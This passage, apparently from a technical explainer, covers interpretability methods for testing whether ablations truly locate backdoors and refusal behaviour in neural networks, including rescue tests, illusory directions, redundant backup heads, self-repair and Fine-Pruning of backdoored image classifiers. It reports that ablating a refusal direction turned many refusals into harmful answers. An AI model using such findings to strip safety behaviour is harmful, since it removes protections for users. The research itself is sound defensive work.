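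Held-out inputs are a weaker check if they share a flaw with the inputs used for the search. Foo and Lee tested their direction on four categories of harm that they had left out when fitting it. But in every category, the harmful requests were naturally worded commands, while the harmless ones came from templates. When they refitted the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, its effect at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79. This was still far more than the 0.03 they measured at layer 8, so the difference between layers remained, but much of the original effect may have come from the style of the prompts.

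In a backdoor experiment, the triggered prompts might be the only ones that begin with an odd phrase, so a direction fitted to them could represent odd openings in general. The experimenter can check this by adding fake triggers of the same length to the untriggered prompts.

To rule out faults in the intervention code, experimenters can run the intact model through it too. In Foo and Lee's baseline, each activation passes through the same code, which returns it unchanged. Similarly, in the grammar study's baseline, the sparse autoencoders rewrite the activations with no features disabled.

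The code also has to work in the control runs. If a bug stopped the random edits from reaching the model, the payload would remain and the candidate would look highly specific. Foo and Lee found a related problem when they removed a direction inside the part of the model that processes sound. The refusal margin didn't change, but only 2% to 3% of what they removed would have survived later processing, so they concluded that the test was uninformative.

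### Putting the removed part back

If an ablation stops a behaviour by removing one particular signal, restoring that signal should bring the behaviour back. This is called a rescue test. Foo and Lee first recorded how far each prompt's activation extended along the refusal direction at the last token, which gives one number per prompt. They then removed the direction, added the recorded amount back at every token position, and calculated

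recovery = (G_restored − G_ablated) / (G_intact − G_ablated)

where G is the refusal margin. Recovery is 0 if restoring the signal does nothing and 1 if it completely undoes the ablation. The ablation had lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25. Average recovery was 0.950, compared with 0.000 for a random control.

Restoring one number could hardly repair a model that the ablation had broken in some general way, so the rescue is good evidence against collateral damage. It is weaker evidence that the direction carries refusal, because it mostly puts back what the ablation removed. At the last token, the restored activation differs from the original only because the ablation also rescales what remains to the original length. The main new finding is that the other tokens don't need their own values.

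Restoring a value recorded on a different input is a harder test. After an ablation on a triggered question about Peru, an experimenter could put back the value recorded on a triggered question about Norway. If the model again gives the wrong city for Peru, the value probably represents the trigger rather than anything about Norway. Foo and Lee did two similar experiments. Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests raised the margin by 7.24. They also fitted a direction to written requests, which never pass through the audio part of the model. Removing this direction during spoken requests had 99% of the effect of removing the original one.

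A rescue can only show recovery in what the experimenter measures, so a claim about what a model writes needs a test on complete answers. Foo and Lee's ablations lowered the margin by similar amounts in four models, but the share of refusals that turned into harmful answers was 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and zero in DeSTA.

### A direction that removes the behaviour without carrying it

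A direction can pass a test on new inputs and still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden units and the output are

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

This becomes a backdoor if x is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and an output of 1 counts as the payload. The signal travels only through h₃. The unit h₁ responds to the trigger but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

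Now consider the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃ at all. With the trigger, h = (1, 0, 1), and its part along v is (½, ½, 0). Without the trigger, h = (0, 0, 0), so its part along v is zero. A paired-input ablation along v therefore gives

(1, 0, 1) − (½, ½, 0) = (½, −½, 1)

and the output is 2 × (−½) + 1 = 0. The payload has disappeared, although the ablation never touched the unit that carries the signal. The difference in h₁ made the edit possible, and the edit pushed h₂ to a value that cancels h₃. Simply projecting out v has the same result here. But if the experimenter replaces all of h₁ and h₂ with their untriggered values, the hidden units are (0, 0, 1) and the payload survives.

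Such directions are easy to find by accident, because some methods search for whatever direction changes the output in the desired way. Makelov and colleagues used one of these methods on GPT-2 small as it completed sentences with the right name. They looked for a direction that represents which name comes first, and tested it on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. They replaced activations with those from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. The table shows the percentage by which this reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

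| What they replaced | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the relevant later weights can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction works about equally well in all three versions. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that the layer's output weights map to zero, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increases the gap. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction activates a pathway through the MLP layer that the model doesn't normally use. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

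### The reply from Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these directions illusions. Several of these researchers had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next weights ignore, so a faithful direction will often include some of that variation.

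Wu and colleagues give the example of the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues regard as the real one in the small network. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that replacing that part alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the correct direction too.

The 20% comes entirely from the length of this vector, whose squared length is 0.2. Makelov and colleagues define the replacement for vectors of length one, and a direct calculation shows that stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full effect. This contradicts a footnote in which Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger. Even with rescaling, the test doesn't rule out the misleading direction v, which also passes. With only one output, the readable parts of all directions that affect it differ only in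 length and sign, so the small network can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs, and there the test distinguished the two directions in the table.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Replacing the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that the gap between scores can shrink without any change in behaviour. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but the model still prefers the right name. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that reliably halves the gap is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

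Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues expect that many directions would succeed at this without revealing anything general.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name order, replacing the residual-stream direction gave the intended answer in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP direction. Although the two papers' titles suggest more disagreement, neither group thinks that GPT-2 keeps the order of the names in that MLP layer. Anyone who removes a payload by ablating a direction should therefore also ablate the whole component. If the payload survives the larger ablation, the result for the direction needs another explanation.

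### Creating a signal or passing it on

Suppose a backdoored model has recogniser heads that detect the trigger, relay heads that copy the result to the last token, and an MLP layer that turns it into a wrong answer. Disabling any one of these could bring the ASR to zero without harming clean accuracy. Random controls, new inputs and a rescue test wouldn't show which of these roles the disabled component played.

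The experimenter can learn more by disabling one part and recording the output of another. If disabling the recogniser heads returns the relay heads' output to its usual untriggered value, the relay heads depend on the recogniser heads for the signal. The experimenter can then keep the recogniser heads disabled and set the relay heads' output to the value it had in an ordinary triggered run. If the payload returns, the recogniser heads act through the relay heads.

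It also helps to test the signal immediately before and after the candidate component. Wu and colleagues did this in GPT-2 for the signal that carries the order of the names. Replacing the best direction they could find produced the intended answer in about 11% of cases at the input to layer 8, 48% at the output of its attention heads, and 69% at the end of the layer. If layer 8 had only passed on a signal already present at the last token, the replacement should have worked about as well at the layer's input.

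Attention heads can also fetch information from earlier tokens, so Wu and colleagues searched those tokens too. One direction across all 16 earlier tokens worked in only 3% of cases. The information might still have been there in a form that a single direction can't capture.

Foo and Lee's results show why it is risky to assume that the layer most sensitive to ablation is the one that computes refusal. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, a single direction separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, although the templates probably make this easier. Removing that direction at layer 8 lowers the refusal margin by only 0.10. Among the layers in their main comparison, the margin depends most on a direction at layer 16, but earlier layers may have computed much of what layer 16 contains. Foo and Lee explicitly do not claim to have found where the model computes refusal.

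Comparing a replacement with an ablation can also reveal what a component contributes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* uses a simplified model in which a component adds βα(x) to the output, where β is fixed and α(x) depends on the input. Replacing the component's value on input B with its value on input A changes the output by β(α(A) − α(B)), while removing it changes the output by −βα(B). The replacement therefore measures how the component's contribution differs between the inputs, and the ablation measures its total contribution on B. Either can be large when the other is small. For example, the neuron n that was always 5 mattered when set to zero but not when replaced with its value on another input.

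### Chance findings and competing explanations

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the very large number of places tested, so some seemed related by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the problem in BERT, an early language model from Google, with randomly set weights. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this untrained network and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Several were statistically significant at the 5% level. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted whether reviews were positive better than chance, although the network had learned nothing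 about reviews.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but it doesn't address the classifier's success, which may be real because even random weights pass on some information about the words in a sentence. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with a randomised one as well as with chance.

An experimenter can test whether the search would produce a candidate even with nothing to find. An untrained network can't serve as the control because it has no backdoor to remove. The experimenter could instead, for example, shuffle the labels that mark prompts as triggered or untriggered, fit a new direction to the shuffled labels, and ablate it in the backdoored model. If the ASR falls as far as it did with the original direction, the search would have produced a candidate in any case. Makelov and colleagues' success with random MLP weights shows that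 this can happen in practice.

Even with more prompts and better statistics, several explanations may fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this partly to overdetermination, where a network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. It cites Méloux and colleagues, who searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't always narrow these to one. The paper recommends trying a wider range of interventions and, if several explanations still fit, reporting all of them.

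In the three-unit network, ablating h₃ and ablating v both change the triggered output from 1 to 0, so each result alone fits a different account of where the signal travels. Setting the output weights to zero one at a time gives a clearer answer, because zeroing the weight on h₃ removes the payload, while zeroing the weight on h₁ or h₂ changes nothing.

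## If the behaviour survives, is the component irrelevant?

A backdoor can survive the loss of a component that helps produce it, because another component may be able to produce the payload alone. Suppose two components of a model, A and B, both respond to the trigger. In an OR arrangement, either is enough to produce the payload. In an AND arrangement, the payload needs both. The table shows whether the payload appears on a triggered input (1) or not (0).

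| Components left intact | OR | AND |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter who disables one component at a time never tests the case in the bottom row, where both are disabled. This doesn't matter in the AND arrangement, because disabling either component removes the payload, which shows that both are necessary. In the OR arrangement, the payload survives each ablation, so A and B both look irrelevant until the experimenter disables them together. Several layers of a backdoored language model might be redundant in this way.

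### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to give A and B credit in both arrangements. Researchers disable every component, restore them one at a time, and measure how much each one adds to the behaviour when it returns. A component's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders of restoration.

With two components there are two orders. In the OR arrangement, A adds 1 if it returns first and 0 if it returns second, since B has already brought the payload back. In the AND arrangement, A adds 0 if it returns first and 1 if it returns second. Its value is therefore

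OR: (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5

AND: (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5

and the same holds for B. The Shapley values correctly show that both components matter, but they are identical in two models that need different treatment. Disabling A alone removes the backdoor in one model and does nothing in the other.

Both the full table and a measure of interaction preserve this difference. If δ is the fall in the behaviour after an ablation, the interaction is δ(A and B) − δ(A) − δ(B), which is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for OR and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for AND.

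### The same components as OR, AND or a sum

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a third arrangement, ADDER, in which the components' contributions add up. Which of the three an experimenter finds can depend on the measure. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the model's score for the wrong answer when the trigger is present, and the payload appears whenever the score is above 1. The intact score is 4 and either component alone gives 2, so this is an OR arrangement. If the payload needs a score above 3, the same two components form an AND arrangement. If the experimenter records the score itself, each ablation lowers it by 2 and the joint ablation lowers it by 4, so the interaction is zero and the arrangement is ADDER.

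A payload that survives an ablation may therefore have lost half of its support without any change in the ASR.

In a sum like this, replacing a component and disabling it can also give opposite impressions. With the threshold at 1, copying A's triggered value into an untriggered run raises the score from 0 to 2 and produces the payload, and the same is true of B. Yet disabling either one on a triggered input leaves the payload in place, without the other having to change to compensate. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that such cases exist for any number of components from two up.

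### Overdetermination

The OR arrangement is a case of overdetermination, which Mueller connects to an old problem for Lewis's account of causes. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and it shatters. If either of them hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it. The shattering doesn't depend on either throw alone, so neither seems to have caused it.

In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can reach it. Mueller thinks preemption is easier to detect in a network, because an experimenter can disable the component that acts first and see which others then matter. Mueller also expects ordinary ablation to find that first component, but this is true only if the backup component doesn't fully make up for its loss. If Billy's rock would have broken the bottle just as well, stopping Suzy's throw doesn't change whether the bottle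 breaks.

Mueller suggests several remedies:

- Disable sets of components, using a greedy search (which adds one component at a time) when there are too many sets to try.
- Activate components on inputs where they are normally inactive, as well as disabling them where they are active.
- Use varied prompts. A component that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms might have the same effect on questions about countries but differ elsewhere.
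- Develop search methods on toy models that contain known redundancy.

Mueller doesn't recommend abandoning counterfactual tests, and acknowledges that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model when the paper appeared in 2024. The effects of components that push towards the same answer usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect. The final answer can still be overdetermined, as the threshold example shows.

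Chen and colleagues activate components as well as disabling them. Disabling components in the intact model reveals all the members of AND and ADDER arrangements, while restoring components in a fully disabled model reveals all the members of OR and ADDER arrangements. A component that matters only in the first test belongs to an AND arrangement, and one that matters only in the second belongs to an OR arrangement.

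Disabling and restoring components one at a time can still miss some of them when arrangements are nested. Suppose the payload needs A and also needs either B or C. Disabling B or C alone leaves the payload in place, and restoring either one alone doesn't bring it back, because A is still missing. Both tests therefore miss B and C. The experimenter could find C by disabling B first and then testing the other components again. Chen and colleagues limit their formal analysis to arrangements that connect directly to the output, partly because further steps make the effects hard to separate.

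### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case in a real language model comes from the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences with the right name. Three attention heads, called name movers, are mainly responsible for writing that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) set these three heads to zero and measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

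| | Intact model | Name movers disabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The contributions don't add up exactly to the margin because other parts of the model contribute too. The name movers' direct contribution fell by 2.52 points, but the margin fell by only 0.28. This is self-repair, in which other components' contributions change after an ablation and partly preserve the behaviour.

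The paper that first mapped this circuit had already identified the eight backup heads, which behave like name movers once the originals are gone. Together the backups gained 1.11 points and the other 133 heads gained 1.17, so the backups account for only about half of the increase among the remaining heads.

Disabling the eight backups alone also does little, lowering the margin by 0.30. Disabling them together with the name movers lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven heads' separate effects (0.67). The effects of disabling heads in a random set of the same size are roughly additive. The two groups therefore resemble an OR arrangement, although about half of the margin remains when both are disabled.

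### Repair on ordinary text

The backup heads were a discovery about one type of sentence. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the data used to train the Pythia models. They disabled single attention heads by resampling and calculated

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

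The direct effect is what the head adds to that score, not counting its influence on later components. Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ablation removes all of it. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete, and for a single head it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, and identified two partial ones.

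One is normalisation. Before turning the residual stream into scores, the model divides it by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream counts for more. If r is the old divisor over the new one, then

change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in direct effect

With an original score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and r = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% adjustment repairs more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation might account for 30% of self-repair. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, r was above 1 in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation, so the choice of replacement affects the amount of repair.

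The other explanation is that some neurons partly erase what earlier components have written. Suppose that a head adds 1 to the score and its output causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. If the head is disabled, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. On any one prompt, a few neurons did most of this erasing, but different neurons did it on different prompts.

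### Conditional co-ablation

An experimenter who knows about the name movers can use them to find their backups. Gong and colleagues do this with a procedure they call conditional co-ablation. It takes a primary set S (here the three name movers) and a list of candidates (the other 141 heads).

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its scores for every token in the vocabulary, z₀.
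2. Disable each candidate u alone and record the change in the scores, z₀ − z_u.
3. Disable all of S together and record the new scores, z_S.
4. Disable S and each candidate u together, and record the further change, z_S − z_{S and u}.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

To measure the size of a change v, Gong and colleagues take the variance of the changes in score across the vocabulary, weighting each token by the probability p that the intact model gave it:

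size(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ

Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and this formula correctly gives such a change a size of zero.

The subtraction in step 5 separates backups from heads that are simply important. A head that matters equally with and without the name movers scores zero, as does a head that never matters. A backup has little effect in step 2 and a larger one in step 4, so it ranks high.

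Gong and colleagues also prove that the runs in steps 3 and 4 can be necessary. Let q be 1 if the primary set is working and 0 if it isn't, and let b be the activation of a backup. If the behaviour depends on q + (1 − q)b, then b has no effect while q is 1. Measuring the backup's activation or gradient in the intact model, or ablating only the backup, therefore can't distinguish it from an irrelevant component.

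They judged the rankings by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking gives 0.5. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model gave 0.603, and ranking them only by their effects after the name movers were removed gave 0.758. Ranking them by the difference between the two effects gave 0.941.

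Even so, only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads. There are so many other heads that a few can outrank a backup without reducing the AUC much. Some of these higher-ranked heads may be real backups that the original researchers missed. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers and then freezing other heads at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal. Freezing the eight known backups reduced the margin by a further 0.57 points, while freezing the procedure's top eight reduced it by 0.90. Freezing random sets of eight reduced it by 0.27 on average, with a large spread.

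The ranking depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads instead of the name movers, choosing sets at similar depths that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The original researchers had identified the backups partly by disabling the name movers, which could favour a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five likely backups using only the intact model. The AUC for these was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

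Results outside this circuit are weaker. In twelve tests on GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of head, the ranking correlated positively with measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the procedure found heads whose removal did more damage than removing random heads, but a gradient-based method that needs less computation did about as well on average. The experimenter must also supply the primary set, which someone investigating an unfamiliar backdoor may not have.

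### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, the components that seem to compensate for a disabled component were already responding to it in the intact model, and the ablation only changes what they respond to.

Ahmad and colleagues studied how four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. They paired each statement with one that had the opposite answer, such as the same sentence with a different city. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer.

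Let a(x) and a(x′) be a core neuron's activations on the two statements. Their midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and their difference is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The experimenter then sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = 0 it has the midpoint value and no longer distinguishes the statements, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value. Solving for λ shows that replacing the activation with any value v amounts to a dose of

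λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 4 and Δ = −4. Setting it to zero gives λ = 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value for a false statement instead of only removing its information. Mean ablation comes closer to λ = 0 on average, but λ still varies between pairs. For one of GPT-2 small's name movers, mean ablation gave a λ outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of pairs.

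### The straight-line law

Ahmad and colleagues next measured how much each later component r contributed at each dose. They replaced r's activation on x with its activation on x′ and recorded how much the margin for the right verdict fell. During the run on x′, they set the core to the mirror-image value, m + λΔ/2.

If r responds to the core in proportion, its contribution must follow a straight line. Write r's activation on x as u(x) + w·a(λ), where w is the strength of the connection from the core and u(x) is everything that r receives from elsewhere. On x′ the activation is u(x′) + w(m + λΔ/2). If each unit of r's activation adds β to the margin, the replacement lowers the margin by

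E(λ) = β[u(x) − u(x′)] − βwΔλ = own + γλ

The first term, own, is the contribution that doesn't come from the core. The slope γ shows how r's contribution changes with the dose. Ahmad and colleagues call r a relay if γ is positive and a counterweight if γ is negative.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B is a counterweight that could be mistaken for a backup. Its own term is −0.195 and its slope is −0.653. In the intact model, where λ = 1, its fitted contribution is −0.85, so it works against the right verdict. The contribution is −0.20 at λ = 0 and +0.46 at λ = −1. The neuron had been subtracting from the score and then stopped, but an experimenter who saw only its contributions before and after an ablation might think it had switched on to repair the damage.

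Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines for 81 components that the core could influence. Of the 68 components with slopes reliably different from zero, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not be typical, because they selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Depending on the model, the lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two doses in between.

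They also tested GPT-2 small on the task with the two names. Seven of the ten later heads that the core could influence followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest, a head already known to work against the correct name, had a slope of −0.89, and the next strongest had a slope of −0.13. This may help explain why so much of the repair in GPT-2 small came from heads outside the eight backups.

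### Is the compensation there before the ablation?

Gong and colleagues found evidence of a gradual response. When they reduced the output of the name movers in steps of 25%, the backups' output grew almost linearly, to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150 times its normal size, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on.

But a straight line doesn't show that a component was already active. In Gong and colleagues' formula, q + (1 − q)b, the effect of the backup is 1 − q, which grows in a straight line from exactly zero as the primary set weakens. The better evidence for Ahmad and colleagues' claim is the contribution at λ = 1, before any ablation. In each of the four models, the counterweight they examined most closely already opposed the right verdict at that point. GPT-2 small's backups, as a group, already favoured the right name by 0.57 points in the intact model, and then favoured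 it more. Their slopes match those of counterweights, but they had no overall opposition for ablation to release.

Differences in dose may also explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Resampling gives a different dose on every token, so even a regular response would look irregular if the experimenter didn't record the doses. This is plausible, but Ahmad and colleagues tested only the two-name task and verdicts on true and false statements. Ordinary text doesn't come in pairs with opposite answers, so it isn't clear how to define the dose for it.

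The evidence on normalisation is another reason to doubt that there is only one mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects. Neither result rules out a larger role on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda estimated its contribution at 30%.

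Within its own tasks, the law also fails for larger doses, where the responses level off. Even between −1 and 1, a curved line predicts responses at held-out doses more accurately than a straight one, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. The curvature is small, so the straight line remains a useful approximation.

### Testing several components together

When a payload survives the ablation of one component, the experimenter can disable that component together with others that might perform the same function. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) gives an example from small transformers that sort sequences. Disabling certain components one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1%, while disabling them all together reduced it by 43.8%. The paper describes this as 14 times the loss expected from the individual results, but 14 is the ratio of the joint loss to the average loss for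 one component. The joint loss should be compared with the sum of the individual losses, which would give a smaller ratio.

The word "redundancy" can also mislead, because researchers use it for opposite results. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* it means that a joint ablation does more damage than the separate ones suggest, as in an OR arrangement. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses it for joint effects smaller than the sum of the separate ones. This is closer to an AND arrangement, where the first ablation does most of the damage and the second adds little. The paper disables groups of three features in a model of cell biology in all seven combinations (each alone, each pair, and all three), which is the most informative design for a small group.

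A joint ablation needs the same controls as a single one. If the payload disappears and clean accuracy holds, the experimenter can restore the components one at a time. In an OR arrangement, restoring any member brings the payload back, while restoring an irrelevant component doesn't. The best starting point is the smallest joint ablation that works, so that components the payload always needs, like A in the nested example, stay intact.

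Cumulative ablation disables components one after another and retests the remaining ones at each step. As Gong and colleagues removed zero, one, two and then three name movers, the average effect of disabling a backup rose from 0.046 to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102. For random heads it stayed between 0.009 and 0.017. The order of removal can matter. In a pure OR arrangement, disabling either A or B first has no effect, so a search that always disables the component whose removal does the most damage has no basis for selecting either.

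Graded ablation multiplies a component's output by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and then 0. It shows whether other components respond gradually, and whether the payload's score starts to fall while the attack success rate is still 100%.

Testing every combination becomes impossible as the number of components grows. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n components, so ten candidates need 1,024 runs over the prompts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in total. Conditional co-ablation needs only 284 runs, but it measures each head's effect only after one particular removal. Some methods sample random combinations of masks instead.

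Grouping components before testing them also reduces the number of tests. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses only the weights to sort attention heads into communities. In six models, it compares three mean ablations: five heads known to help the model continue repeated sequences, the rest of their community, and the whole community. An experimenter with a suspected backdoor head could do the same in three runs, but would still miss a backup component outside the community.

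## Does pruning remove backdoors from image classifiers?

Pruning can disable a backdoor in an image classifier, sometimes with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Pruning works less well when the backdoor uses the same neurons as normal classification. A pruned network that no longer responds to its trigger can regain the backdoor after very little training.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network and has some clean data for testing it, but doesn't know whether the network contains a backdoor. Earlier researchers had noticed that triggered images activate neurons that are dormant, or nearly inactive, on clean images. Liu and colleagues therefore suspected that backdoors use a network's spare capacity, and that removing the dormant neurons would remove the backdoor.

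Their networks were convolutional, so each layer consisted of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the input and respond to a local pattern. Liu and colleagues call each filter's output a neuron. They ran each network on clean inputs and recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then removed these neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%.

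| Task | Trigger | Payload | ASR before | ASR after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising faces | A particular pair of sunglasses | One chosen person's name | 99% | 0% |
| Recognising spoken digits | A noise pattern | The next digit up | 77% | 13% |
| Recognising traffic signs | A Post-It note | Any wrong type of sign | 98% | 35% |

The last figure is hard to compare with the others because any mistake on a sign with a note counts as a success for the attacker, and a note might cause some mistakes even in a network without a backdoor.

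### Dormant neurons

A neuron's dormancy only correlates with its role in the backdoor. Liu and colleagues saw this as pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons they removed were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, and removing them changed nothing. The next were activated only by triggered inputs, and removing them sharply reduced the attack success rate (ASR). The last were needed for clean inputs, and clean accuracy began to fall. The activity ranking alone couldn't separate the first group from the second. The causal evidence for the second group's role is the fall in ASR when those neurons were removed.

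A customer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the fall in attack success rate (ASR), so the rule for when to stop pruning relies on clean accuracy. In the three networks, the ASR dropped only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer. This shows that the backdoor needed something among the removed neurons, but most of them were probably irrelevant to it. Restoring them in small groups would narrow down which ones mattered.

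Zero ablation often gives later layers an unfamiliar value. This doesn't happen with a dormant neuron whose output is exactly zero on clean inputs, because zero ablation is then the same as paired-input ablation.

Whether pruning appears to work also depends on how much accuracy loss is allowed. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied Fine-Pruning to object detectors, which find and label objects in a scene. For three detectors, the ASR fell below 50% once the pruning threshold passed 50% to 70%, but by then they also performed very badly on clean images. The paper attributes the lower ASR to this collapse in performance. Against triggers that make objects disappear, more pruning raised the ASR, as expected if a failing detector misses objects anyway.

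### Backdoors that share neurons with normal work

Liu and colleagues also built networks in which the backdoor and the ordinary task used the same neurons. Before pruning, these networks were about as accurate on clean inputs as the first set, and their backdoors worked about as well. Pruning in order of activity mostly failed to remove these backdoors. In the face network, the ASR fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the speech network, lowering the ASR to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% in the first speech network.

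A backdoor therefore doesn't need dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues suggest that a trigger could instead suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or make a shared neuron respond more strongly than usual.

Their full defence adds a second stage, in which the customer fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data. This table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for two of the tasks.

| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
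| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech, mostly separate neurons | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, mostly separate neurons | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 90% | 42% | 37% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the results to how gradient descent works. A neuron that stays at zero on every clean input receives no gradient, so fine-tuning doesn't change its weights and pruning has to remove it. If clean inputs activate the neuron, fine-tuning can change its weights and disrupt the backdoor.

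The face network doesn't fit this explanation well. Fine-tuning alone reduced its ASR from 100% to zero, even in the version whose backdoor neurons were supposedly dormant. Perhaps those neurons were slightly active on some clean images, or changes to other weights outweighed their effect.

Pruning followed by fine-tuning is a better defence than pruning alone but a worse ablation test. Fine-tuning changes the weights that remain, so a fall in attack success rate afterwards doesn't show what the pruned neurons had been doing.

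### Choosing neurons by their sensitivity

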